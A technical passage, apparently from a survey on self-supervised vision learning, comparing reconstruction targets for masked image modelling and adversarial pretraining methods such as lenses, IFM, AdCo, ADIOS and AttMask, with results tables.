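This is a fair criticism of squared error, because that loss measures variance. It doesn't show that a single low-variance direction is more informative than a single high-variance one. A few directions hold most of the variance in photographs, so the low-variance set contains far more directions than the high-variance set. The high-variance directions are also quite informative, since their accuracy is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

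The order of learning adds to the problem. In a simple linear model, gradient descent reduces the error along each direction at a rate proportional to the variance along it, so the outline in the example would take 100 times as long to learn as the brightness. Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders also learned the low-variance directions last. They suggest that this is why MAE needs such long training and why its features are still improving after 1,600 epochs.

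They also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An encoder with a large enough output can therefore be good at both reconstruction and recognition, but the reconstruction loss alone does not select such an encoder.

The argument is weaker for images without a background, such as handwritten digits, where the strokes that identify the digit also account for most of the variance. In the linear analysis, masking brought reconstruction closer to classification on CIFAR-100 but mostly moved it further away on digits. Adding Gaussian noise to the input provably doesn't change how closely the two match, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so preserves the directions' ranking by variance.

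That last result does not carry over to transformers. In *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) pretrained a ViT-Base encoder to reproduce unaltered images, and it reached only 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. An encoder pretrained to remove Gaussian noise reached 82.7%. The linear autoencoder has to compress the image, but ViT-Base has 768 numbers for each patch of 768 pixel values, so without noise it can probably just copy the input.

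### Filtering the pixels

Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) had argued in *BEiT* that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity on short-range dependencies and high-frequency detail, which is a reason to use targets with less fine detail. Fine detail has little variance in photographs, so Balestriero and LeCun's criticism is instead a reason to use targets with less smooth colour.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PixMIM*, removed the fine detail. Their method converts the target image into frequencies, discards every pattern that repeats more than 40 times across the image, and converts the rest back into pixels. This removes about 90% of the frequencies. PixMIM also crops images less aggressively, because MAE's visible patches covered only 17.1% of the main object on average. The ablation separates the two changes, using ViT-Base encoders pretrained for 300 epochs:

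| Change to MAE | Fine-tuned (%) | Linear probe (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 |
| Filtered target | 82.8 | 62.7 | 45.3 |
| Gentler cropping | 82.9 | 62.5 | 44.3 |
| Both | 83.2 | 63.3 | 46.2 |

Filtering the target improved the linear probe by 1.2 points and segmentation by 1.4. A stronger filter, which kept only 30 repetitions, did slightly worse, perhaps because it also removed the edges of objects.

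A similar experiment with MAE had the opposite result. Predicting only the 96 largest of each patch's 768 principal components lowered linear-probe accuracy from 73.5% to 72.3%. The MAE experiment used a larger encoder and longer training, and it filtered each patch separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Accuracy rose slightly, to 73.9%, when MAE predicted pixels normalized by each patch's mean and standard deviation. This normalization removes the patch's overall brightness, which is the kind of high-variance content that should be removed according to Balestriero and LeCun's argument.

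Another approach keeps pixels as the target but changes how low-level detail reaches the decoder. In *Improving Pixel-based MIM by Reducing Wasted Modeling Capability* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used low-level features from the encoder's early layers to help with reconstruction, and reported better results than MAE on several downstream tasks.

Jiahao Xie and colleagues masked frequencies instead of patches. Their encoder receives either a blurred image and predicts the missing fine detail, or an image without its coarse content and predicts the coarse content. Fine-tuned accuracy was 82.4% for the first task and 82.3% for the second. Choosing between the two at random for each image gave 83.1%, compared with 82.9% for both MAE and BEiT after the same number of epochs, and 81.8% without pretraining. Neither fine detail nor coarse content is therefore a bad target in itself, at least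 as measured by fine-tuning. *Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) later replaced the fixed filters with ones adapted to each image's frequencies.

### Gradient histograms and discrete tokens

Comparisons of targets are most useful when the rest of the method is fixed. In *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2021) pretrained the same network with several targets and then fine-tuned it. Their own method, MaskFeat, predicts histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of local edges. Computing these histograms involves measuring the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each pixel, counting the directions within small cells, and scaling each histogram to unit length, so the result barely changes with lighting or contrast.

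| Target | ImageNet photographs (%) | Kinetics-400 videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Pixel colours | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| Discrete tokens | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| Gradient histograms | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Features from DINO (self-supervised) | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Features from a transformer trained on labels | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Predicted class of each patch | 78.8 | – |

Gradient histograms beat pixels by 1.1 points on photographs and 1.5 on video, although computing them requires no knowledge of objects. This result depended on scaling the histograms, which removes differences in contrast. That supports the idea that high-variance content such as lighting is part of the trouble with pixels.

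Features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did slightly better still. But DINO was trained to match different views of the same image, so some of that gain comes from this other pretext task. The last two rows show that a target can also be too abstract. Chen Wei and colleagues suggest that features trained on class labels ignore differences in shape and texture within an object, so predicting them teaches the network little about the object's structure.

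The discrete tokens come from BEiT. A separate network, the tokeniser, turns each image into a 14 × 14 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches in blocks, and the encoder has to identify the token at each hidden position. In BEiT's ablation, predicting pixels instead gave 81.0% accuracy, which was worse than no pretraining and almost two points below predicting tokens.

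That advantage depends on the rest of the method. It shrank to 0.3 points in MaskFeat's comparison. With MAE, tokens gave 85.3% after fine-tuning, about the same as normalised pixels at 85.4%, and did worse in the linear probe. But BEiT's official code, run with an encoder the same size as MAE's, gave 85.2% with tokens and 83.5% with pixels. BEiT has only a linear layer after its encoder, so the encoder must predict the pixel values, whereas in MAE a decoder does much of that work. MAE also hides more of the image.

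### Targets from a moving copy

*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on speech, text or images to predict the outputs of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the first's, as in I-JEPA. Because the averaged network processes the complete input, its vector for a hidden patch also contains information about the rest of the image. iBOT also uses an averaged network, but it predicts a probability distribution over learned categories for each hidden patch and adds a loss that matches whole views of an image.

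*Masked Image Modeling with Local Multi-Scale Reconstruction* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compiled results for ViT-Base encoders pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The methods differ in their masks, losses and training time as well as their prediction targets.

| Method | Target | Fine-tuned (%) | Pretraining (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | Discrete tokens | 83.2 | 1,920 |
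| MAE | Pixels | 83.6 | 1,760 |
| iBOT | Averaged network's categories | 83.8 | 4,040 |
| MaskFeat | Gradient histograms | 84.0 | 6,240 |
| data2vec | Averaged network's features | 84.2 | 2,400 |

All five are within one point of each other. Tests with a frozen encoder separate such methods much more clearly, and they don't automatically favour learned targets. Wei, Gupta and Morgado (2024), in *Towards Latent Masked Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, list a linear-probe accuracy of 60.3% for data2vec and 67.8% for MAE. They attribute data2vec's lower score to the placeholders that replace hidden patches, which its encoder receives during pretraining but not afterwards. Adding placeholders to the input of MAE's encoder lowered its linear-probe accuracy by 14 points.

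### Collapse and correlated features

Learned targets can fail in ways that pixel targets cannot. Yibing Wei and colleagues studied these failures on ImageNet-100, starting with a simple design in which one encoder processes the visible patches, a second encoder processes the hidden ones, and a decoder predicts the second encoder's vectors from the first's. When they trained all three networks by gradient descent to minimise the squared prediction error, the encoders soon collapsed and gave every image the same vector.

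The problems were fixed one at a time, and each row of the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. Nearest-neighbour accuracy here uses only the closest image.

| Change | Nearest neighbour (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both encoders trained together | 0.9 | 7.9 | – |
| Moving average as target encoder | 18.8 | 39.3 | 79.7 |
| Contrastive loss between patches | 30.0 | 53.4 | 86.0 |
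| 90% hidden instead of 75% | 53.3 | 70.4 | 87.6 |
| Gaps between patches | 54.6 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
| Limit on similarity between patches | 56.8 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Redesigned decoder and projection head | 63.3 | 77.3 | 89.9 |
| *MAE, for comparison* | 30.0 | 59.9 | 88.3 |

The moving average prevented full collapse, but the features were still much worse than MAE's. Squared error with learned targets does not require different patches to have different vectors, whereas real pixels vary across an image whatever the encoder does. The next change addressed this by replacing squared error with InfoNCE, using the other hidden patches of the same image as negatives. In principle this loss also has a shortcut, because both encoders and the decoder receive each patch's position, which is enough to tell patches apart. The rise in accuracy shows that training did not settle on that solution.

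Hiding 90% of the patches helped most, adding 23 points to nearest-neighbour accuracy. Yibing Wei and colleagues argue that neighbouring patches are even more alike in their features than in their pixels. Two patches of a dog's flank can differ in every pixel, yet a good encoder represents both as dog fur. A model can then solve the task by copying a neighbour's features, which becomes easier as the features become more abstract. A mask that hides enough for pixel prediction may therefore hide too little for feature prediction. The gaps, which average 4 pixels, serve the same purpose as those Doersch and colleagues left between patches in 2015.

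One part of the new decoder starts each hidden position from a weighted blend of the features of nearby visible patches. This blend already provides what interpolation would, so the decoder doesn't need to copy and has to learn only what is missing. This raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3%. Using eight decoder layers instead of three reduced accuracy to 35.9%, although a deeper decoder had improved MAE's features with pixel targets.

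The final method's lead over MAE in the linear probe is uncertain, because the paper gives MAE's accuracy as 59.9% in some tables, which makes the lead 17 points, and 70.4% in another, which makes it 7. On the full ImageNet, the method's linear-probe accuracy was 72.0%, compared with MAE's 67.8%, and its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 12.2%. It also tracked objects through video better, scoring 65.5 against MAE's 57.5, so predicting features had not made the encoder worse at representing where objects are.

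### What large vision encoders predict

Several of the largest recent vision encoders predict features. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), V-JEPA's loss is the sum of absolute differences between predicted and target features. V-JEPA 2 applies feature prediction to larger networks and more video. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) still counts models that reconstruct pixels, such as VideoMAE, among the leading methods for video, alongside V-JEPA.

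V-JEPA 2.1 changed the objective to improve local detail, predicting features for visible patches as well as hidden ones and applying a loss at several encoder layers. Including visible patches in the loss had lowered accuracy for SimMIM and MAE, but V-JEPA 2.1 is less prone to copying because the target for a visible patch also depends on parts of the video hidden from the encoder. Its features may still lack some spatial information. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports that models in this family generally represent three-dimensional geometry less well than models trained to match different views.

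DINOv3 combines view matching with iBOT's prediction of hidden patches. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), its largest version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a known problem at this scale, in which the features of individual patches deteriorate during long training. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between all the patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the network.

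Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, measured how iBOT's loss affects local information. They trained DINO with and without this loss on ImageNet, using four encoder sizes. Adding it improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size. To measure how much local information the features lost, they tested how well a linear model could recover colours, edges and textures from each patch's features, and how often patches from a small crop matched the correct region of the full image.

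What got worse depended on the size of the encoder. In the two smaller encoders, colours and textures remained about as easy to recover, but matching accuracy fell by 11.8 and 16.9 points. In the two larger ones, matching accuracy improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but all six measures of colour, edges and texture declined in the final layer. Switching off iBOT's loss also switched off the masking, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the target from that of the mask.

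Gram anchoring recovered only some of what was lost. In a ViT-Base encoder, it raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%. Starting from an earlier network trained without iBOT's loss raised it to 40.8%. In a ViT-Large encoder, anchoring to that kind of network made colours and textures easier to recover but reduced matching accuracy. All six measures also stayed below those of an encoder trained without iBOT's loss. These encoders are much smaller than DINOv3's largest version and saw far fewer images, so the balance may differ at that scale.

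## Adversaries that alter images, embeddings or masks

Choosing negatives, mask shapes or prediction targets by hand requires some idea of which shortcut to block. Adversarial methods instead use an opponent, the adversary, which changes images, vectors or masks during training so as to raise the pretext loss. The encoder $f$ learns to lower the loss despite the adversary's changes $a$:

$$\min_f \max_a \mathcal{L}(f, a)$$

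The premise is that an adversary will first remove the features a network exploits first, because removing them raises the loss most. If that is right, training can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) applies the premise to contrastive learning, where the adversary makes easy negatives harder, and to masked modelling, where it stops the network from restoring patches through their similarity to neighbouring ones.

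An adversary can raise the loss by hiding a shortcut, such as a watermark, but also by hiding content that the encoder needs. If it blacks out the whole photograph, for example, the encoder has nothing to learn from. Every method therefore has to limit the adversary, and the results depend heavily on the limits chosen.

### A lens in front of the encoder

Minderer and colleagues call their image-altering network a lens. It turns an image $x$ into an altered version $g(x)$ of the same size, which then goes to the encoder $f$. With pretext label $y$, the loss of the lens is

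$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \lVert x - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the lens for making the pretext task harder, and the second penalises changes to the pixels. The changes have no fixed limit, but $\lambda$ sets how heavily they are penalised. In a variant for classification tasks, the first term rewards the lens for steering the encoder towards the label it predicts to be least likely.

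A squared penalty can be lower for a strong change to a small area than for a faint change to the whole image. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels with colour values between 0 and 1, shifting every value by 0.1 gives a penalty of 1,505 before multiplying by $\lambda$, while changing a logo of 20 × 20 pixels by 0.5 gives only 300. Minderer and colleagues suspect that this limited the lens on one of their tasks, predicting the relative position of two patches. On that task, the lens could replace randomly dropping colour channels, but standardising the colours of each patch remained important.

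They first tested the premise on the CIFAR-10 images with planted arrows. The lens raised linear-probe accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8%, close to the 81.8% for images without an arrow. With artificial colour fringes, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 73.5%. The lens recovered roughly nine tenths of the lost accuracy in both cases, although a small arrow is almost the easiest shortcut for it to erase.

On ImageNet they compared the lens with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler adversary that shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. In the exemplar task, an early relative of contrastive learning, the network matches altered copies of the same photograph. The table gives linear-probe accuracy:

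| Pretext task | No adversary (%) | FGSM (%) | Lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Relative patch position | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 39.3 | 40.9 |

On ImageNet, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points, but FGSM alone achieved between 40% and 90% of that gain. Much of this benefit may therefore come from adversarial training in general. The lens had a clearer advantage when the same features were used to classify scenes in another dataset, Places205. It raised accuracy there by 1.2 to 2.0 points, while FGSM lowered accuracy on two of the four tasks.

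Giving the probe features from both the original and the altered image doesn't explain the improvement. The baseline used two copies of its features to match the size, and features from altered images alone still scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than a single copy of the baseline features.

Comparing an image before and after the lens alters it also reveals what the encoder was using. On the exemplar task, the lens changed the colour of whole images, which suggests that the encoder had matched photographs by their average colour. On the rotation task, it concealed text and watermarks. It altered dogs' eyes and noses even at the highest penalty per pixel, but their legs only when the penalty was lower. This order fits the premise, but it also shows that the lens removes useful features as readily as useless ones.

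The features that make a pretraining task easy also depend on the data. Minderer and colleagues trained one lens on ImageNet and another on a million frames from YouTube videos, then looked for the images where the two lenses' changes differed most. The ImageNet lens changed pictures of dogs more, and dogs are overrepresented there. The YouTube lens changed strong horizontal and vertical edges more, possibly because many videos have black bars. Pretraining on the video frames gave worse features than pretraining on ImageNet, and the lens closed about half of that gap on ImageNet classification.

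### No linear-probe gain for SimCLR

Minderer and colleagues also added the lens to SimCLR, but linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet stayed below the baseline's 68.9% at every value of $\lambda$. Accuracy was higher when the lens could change less of the image. The lens mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, which resembles the colour distortion and blurring that SimCLR already applies. Without those two augmentations, the lens did improve accuracy, but not beyond the level that SimCLR reached with them.

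The lens also had effects that the ImageNet probe did not measure. When shape and texture suggested different classes, SimCLR followed shape in 28.9% of cases without the lens and in more than 40% with it. After fine-tuning on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks, the lens raised the average score from 48.8 to 51.5. Nearly all of that gain came from structured tasks, such as counting objects, where the score rose from 33.8 to 40.2. On natural photographs, the score fell from 51.1 to 50.0. Texture may be useful for classifying ordinary photographs, in which case an adversary that discourages its use would improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

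Other methods attack the contrastive loss without training a lens. They compute a new perturbation $\delta$ for each image at each step, subject to a fixed limit on its size:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f;\, t(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here $t(x)$ is an augmented view. According to Qi and Shah, the variants differ mainly in which views they attack. One perturbs a single view, while adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) perturbs both views of the positive pair. Most of these methods aim to make the encoder robust to deliberate attacks on its input, which is a separate goal from avoiding shortcuts.

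### Moving the vectors instead of the pixels

A small change to pixels can hide a watermark, but it can hardly turn a red car into a blue one. Robinson and colleagues therefore attack the encoder's output vectors in their 2021 method, implicit feature modification (IFM). Let $v$ be the anchor's vector, $v^+$ the positive's and $v_j^-$ that of negative $j$, all of unit length. If $p^+$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities that InfoNCE assigns to the positive and to negative $j$, the gradients of the loss are

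$$\nabla_{v_j^-}\ell = \frac{p_j}{\tau}\,v, \qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell = -\frac{1-p^+}{\tau}\,v$$

Both lie along the anchor's own vector. To raise the loss as much as possible with a step of length $\varepsilon$, the adversary should move every negative straight towards the anchor's direction and the positive straight away from it:

$$v_j^- \to v_j^- + \varepsilon v, \qquad v^+ \to v^+ - \varepsilon v$$

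Since $v$ has length 1, this adds $\varepsilon$ to the similarity of each negative and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from that of the positive. The worst perturbation doesn't have to be searched for, because its effect is a fixed change to the similarities. IFM trains on the average of the ordinary and perturbed losses.

Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9, ten negatives have similarity 0.1, the temperature is 0.2 and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1:

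| | Ordinary loss | Perturbed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the positive | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of each negative | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the positive | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| Loss | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Robinson and colleagues interpret the perturbation as removing the features that the encoder currently uses to tell the pair from the negatives, which forces it to find others. To illustrate, they perturbed the vectors of ImageNet photographs and looked up the nearest real image to each. As the budget grew, the positive for a photograph of a car changed to a similar car, then to one with a different pose and colour, and finally to another type of vehicle. This fits their interpretation, but any vector moved away from the anchor would tend to end up near less similar images.

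### A constant margin

All their experiments use the same budget for the positive and every negative. With similarities $s^+$ and $s_j$, the perturbed loss then simplifies to

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \ln\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_j e^{(s_j - s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

This is InfoNCE with a margin of $2\varepsilon$. In the example, the positive's similarity must exceed the negatives' by an extra 0.2 to reach the same loss as without the margin. Having $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times as many negatives with the same similarities, about 27 instead of ten, would have the same effect on the loss.

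Rho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through the Lens of Margins*, worked out what such a margin does to the gradient. For one anchor it multiplies every part of the gradient by the same number, which for IFM is

$$\frac{1}{1 - (1 - e^{-2\varepsilon/\tau})\,p^+}$$

In the example this is 2.15. The perturbed loss pushes the encoder in the same direction as the ordinary loss, but more strongly. If a red anchor has both red and blue negatives, their relative influence does not change, so IFM does not remove colour the way using only red negatives would.

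The margin does change the balance between anchors. At this temperature and budget, the gradient is 1.5 times its usual size for an anchor whose positive has a probability of 50%, and 2.7 times for one at 99%. Training therefore continues for longer on pairs that the encoder can already identify, which counteracts the way the gradient shrinks once a simple feature has made the negatives easy. This could help the encoder learn further features, and because colour keeps its influence, it might avoid the loss of colour that harder negatives can cause. But the extra weight goes mainly to anchors that the existing features already handle, so it is less clear why the encoder should learn a different feature from them.

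The geometry also weakens the case for describing this as feature removal. Subtracting 0.1 of the anchor's vector from a positive at similarity 0.9 shortens the positive more than it rotates it. The similarity falls to 0.80, but it would be 0.88 if the positive were rescaled to length 1. Robinson and colleagues considered versions that restore the length but kept the simpler one. Separate budgets for different negatives would change their relative weights and so fit the description of feature removal better, but they would require a way to set each budget.

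Other work on margins gives mixed support for this mechanism. Rho and colleagues tested the separate effects of margins and found the largest gains from giving more weight to positives and from a scaling that depends on the positive's angle and probability. The other effects brought only small gains. *eMargin* (2025) replaces the constant margin with an adaptive one for time series, where consecutive moments are positives and an encoder can exploit their continuity.

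### Evidence for implicit feature modification

Whatever the mechanism, IFM reduced feature suppression on Trifeature, a dataset of synthetic images varying in colour, shape and texture. Robinson and colleagues trained encoders at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, with three random seeds each, and IFM improved linear-probe accuracy on all three features at every temperature. This is the best evidence for the method, because tuning the temperature or the hardness of negatives had improved accuracy on some features but reduced it on others.

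The gains are smaller on photographs. With momentum contrast on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at a budget of 0.05. Larger budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 gave 80.9% and 80.7%, so the method does not need careful tuning. Over eight other runs, the perturbed loss alone averaged 76.0% and the ordinary loss 75.9%, while their combination did better than either. Robinson and colleagues infer that the model learns complementary features from the two losses. That is hard to reconcile with the algebra, since both losses push in the same direction for any one anchor. The combination shifts weight between anchors more mildly, which may work better than a strong shift.

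They also tested which kind of features IFM improved. They altered training images slightly until a linear probe predicted a random wrong label, then retrained the probe on these images. With the original labels, the probe has to rely on features that survive small pixel changes, and IFM did better than SimCLR on ordinary test images. With the wrong labels, the probe can learn only from fragile features, and the two methods performed similarly, at 55.5% for IFM and 56.7% for SimCLR. IFM therefore seems to strengthen robust features without losing the fragile ones.

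The results on lung scans are less consistent. Robinson and colleagues used scans from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and predicted several clinical outcomes from the frozen features. At a budget of 0.1, the share of variance explained in a measure of how much air patients can breathe out in one second rose from 0.566 to 0.615. For emphysema type and breathlessness, the best results were at most about a point better than the baseline, and the best budget varied from 0.1 to 1.0. No single budget improved every measure, and not all the gains were statistically significant.

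Robinson and colleagues also found that ACL did better than IFM on test images altered by an attacker but worse on unaltered images. They attribute this to where the perturbation occurs, since changes to pixels mainly affect low-level features.

### Negatives learned by gradient ascent

IFM computes a new perturbation for each anchor. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, instead train one set of adversarial negatives for all anchors. Their starting point is momentum contrast, which replaces only the oldest of its stored negatives at each step, so the others lag behind the encoder. AdCo treats the whole store as adjustable vectors of unit length. The encoder is updated to lower the contrastive loss, and the negatives to raise it. For negative $n_k$ and a batch of $N$ anchors with vectors $q_i$, the gradient is

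$$\nabla_{n_k}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(n_k \mid q_i)\, q_i$$

where $p(n_k \mid q_i)$ is the probability of mistaking the negative for the positive of anchor $i$. If that probability is 30% for one anchor and 1% for another, the first pulls the negative 30 times as strongly. Negatives thus move towards the anchors that they already resemble, and they follow the encoder as it changes.

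Hu and colleagues have no guarantee that this adversarial training converges, but they report that it works in practice. After ten epochs on ImageNet, AdCo reached 44.4% in a linear probe, almost five points more than momentum contrast. It reached 73.2% after 200 epochs and 75.7% after 800, compared with 74.3% for BYOL after a similarly long run.

Robinson and colleagues, however, found that AdCo reached only 78.9% on ImageNet-100, compared with 80.4% for momentum contrast without an adversary. They had used the same settings for both methods and tuned them for momentum contrast. When each method used its original ImageNet settings, AdCo led by 72.4% to 71.8%, so the adversary had a smaller effect than ordinary tuning.

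The learned negatives also don't have to correspond to any photograph. If many dog images lie close together, a negative can move in among them and push them away from that region, much as a false negative would. Like MoCHi's mixed vectors, learned negatives cannot supply a feature that the encoder's output lacks.

### A network that learns what to hide

An adversary that alters masks chooses which part of the image to remove. *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) trains such an adversary in a method called ADIOS. A mask network takes one view of an image and selects what to hide. The encoder learns to match the vector of the masked view to that of another, complete view, using the loss of SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam, which resembles BYOL without the averaged network. The mask network is trained to raise this loss while the encoder is trained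 to lower it. ADIOS never reconstructs pixels, so interpolating colours across a hole is of no direct use to the encoder.

Two restrictions keep the mask network from hiding everything. It has to produce several masks, usually four or six, whose values at each pixel add up to 1, so the masks divide the image between them. That still leaves a trivial solution, in which one mask takes the whole image and the others take nothing. A penalty on each mask prevents this:

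$$p_n = \frac{1}{\sin(\pi a_n)}$$

Here $a_n$ is the average value of mask $n$. The penalty is 1 when a mask covers half the image, 1.4 at a quarter, 3.2 at a tenth and 32 at a hundredth, and it grows the same way as the mask approaches full coverage. The mask network is trained to raise the loss while keeping the penalty low, so it has to raise the loss by choosing what to cover.

On photographs from STL10, the resulting masks often covered recognisable parts, such as a bird's wings or a horse's face. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with a small network, ResNet-18, on a version of ImageNet-100 reduced to 96 × 96 pixels. They also tried a cheaper version on the full-size photographs, which applies only one randomly chosen mask at each step:

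| Base method | Small images: without masks (%) | Small images: ADIOS (%) | Full size: without masks (%) | Full size: one mask per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 55.1 | 55.9 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| SimSiam | 59.5 | 60.4 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| BYOL | 56.3 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 80.8 |

BYOL gained five to six points and SimSiam about one. SimCLR gained slightly in one setting and lost 1.4 points in the other. The lens had also not helped SimCLR in a linear probe on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues lacked the computing power to test on the full ImageNet.

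Their controls support the idea that the choice of region matters. On the small images, random masks in the style of MAE reduced average accuracy from 57.0% without any mask to 43.7%, while ADIOS raised it to 59.2%. On rendered scenes of simple objects, masking the objects' true outlines scored 0.373 for recognising which objects were present, close to the 0.377 for ADIOS. Swapping the outlines between images kept the size of the hidden area the same but reduced the score to 0.332, below the 0.352 without masks. The poor results for random masks don't contradict MAE's success, because an encoder that matches views has no decoder to fill in what is missing.

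### Attention, parts and predicted loss

*What to Hide from Your Students* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2022) introduces AttMask, whose adversary is a rule for choosing difficult masks rather than a second trained network. AttMask builds on iBOT, whose averaged teacher network assigns each patch an attention weight in its final layer. This weight determines how much the patch contributes to the vector for the whole image. AttMask hides the patches with the highest weights from the student.

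*SemMAE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) divides each image into six parts, such as the head and body of an animal, and uses them to guide MAE's masks. It finds the parts without labels by refining the attention maps of a pretrained iBOT network.

*Bootstrap Masked Visual Modeling via Hard Patches Mining* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the adversarial objective. It adds a small decoder to MAE. Given a pair of hidden patches, this decoder predicts which will have the larger reconstruction error. Before masking, a moving-average copy of the model ranks all the patches of an image by predicted error, and the mask covers some of those ranked highest.

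| Method | Base method | Measure | Usual masks (%) | Guided masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttMask | iBOT | Linear probe | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| SemMAE | MAE | Linear probe | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Hard patches mining | MAE with loss prediction | Fine-tuning | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The gains are all modest, and each has its own possible explanation besides the mask. SemMAE relies on a pretrained iBOT, a stronger model than MAE, so some of its gain might come from iBOT's pretraining. But parts taken from iBOT without refinement gave 63.6%, no better than random masks, so access to iBOT was not enough. SemMAE's linear-probe accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.7% with smaller patches of 8 pixels, but that version also discards the three quarters of patches most likely to be background.

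In hard patches mining, learning to predict the reconstruction loss raises MAE's fine-tuned accuracy from 82.23% to 82.49%, even if the masks stay random. Using the predicted loss to choose the masks raises it further, to 82.95%. High reconstruction error is an imperfect sign of important content, because fine texture is also hard to predict. Haochen Wang and his co-authors therefore repeated the experiment with DINO's features as the target, and the full method raised accuracy from 83.46% to 84.13%. The similar gain suggests that the benefit does not depend on hiding pixel-level texture.

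Tests with altered backgrounds give more direct evidence about shortcuts. If an encoder recognises animals partly by the grass behind them, its accuracy should fall when they appear in front of something else. ADIOS improved accuracy by an average of 1.0 points on original images and 2.5 points on images with a background from a random class. AttMask, trained on a fifth of ImageNet, improved accuracy by 0.7 and 2.9 points.

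Shi and colleagues attribute ADIOS's results to masks that often hide the background, but AttMask hides mainly the object. When Kakogeorgiou and colleagues hid the least attended patches instead, which are mostly background, accuracy on the images with random backgrounds fell from 59.4% to 55.2%. ADIOS uses several masks per image, and some cover parts of the object, so hiding the background may not explain its results.

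In Qi and Shah's AdPE, the adversary distorts the relative patch coordinates that a masked model receives. The aim is again to make a patch harder to reconstruct from its immediate surroundings, but the contents of the visible patches stay intact.

### How hard the mask should be

If harder masks were always better, hiding the most difficult patches throughout training should work best. Haochen Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the share of hidden patches that they chose for high predicted loss, filling the rest of the mask at random. The table gives fine-tuned accuracy at three mask ratios:

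| Share chosen for high predicted loss | 50% hidden (%) | 75% hidden (%) | 90% hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36 | 82.49 | 82.48 |
| Rising from none to half | 82.56 | 82.95 | 82.66 |
| Rising from none to all | – | 82.67 | – |
| All from the start | 82.19 | 81.40 | 80.59 |

Some extra difficulty helped, but always hiding the hardest patches was worse than random masking at every ratio. The gap grew from 0.2 points with half the image hidden to 1.9 points with 90% hidden. At high ratios, such a mask covers almost the whole object and leaves mainly background, from which no network could infer the missing details. Hiding easy patches instead gave 82.36% at a ratio of 75%, only 0.13 points below random masking.

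SemMAE shows the same limit with larger differences because a linear probe is more sensitive. Random masks gave 66.8% accuracy. Hiding 75% of the patches within each part gave about the same, 66.5%, while hiding 75% of the parts entirely reduced accuracy to 52.9%. Neither strategy helped on its own, but moving gradually from hiding patches within parts to hiding whole parts raised accuracy to 68.7%.

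AttMask's results also support leaving some clues. On the full ImageNet, revealing a few of the most attended patches raised accuracy from 75.7% to 76.1%, though it did not help when training on a fifth of the data. Masking every training image instead of half reduced nearest-neighbour accuracy from 49.4% to 44.2%, barely above the 43.4% without masking. These results agree with Xie and Alanwar's finding for I-JEPA that the mask hiding the most coarse content was not the best.

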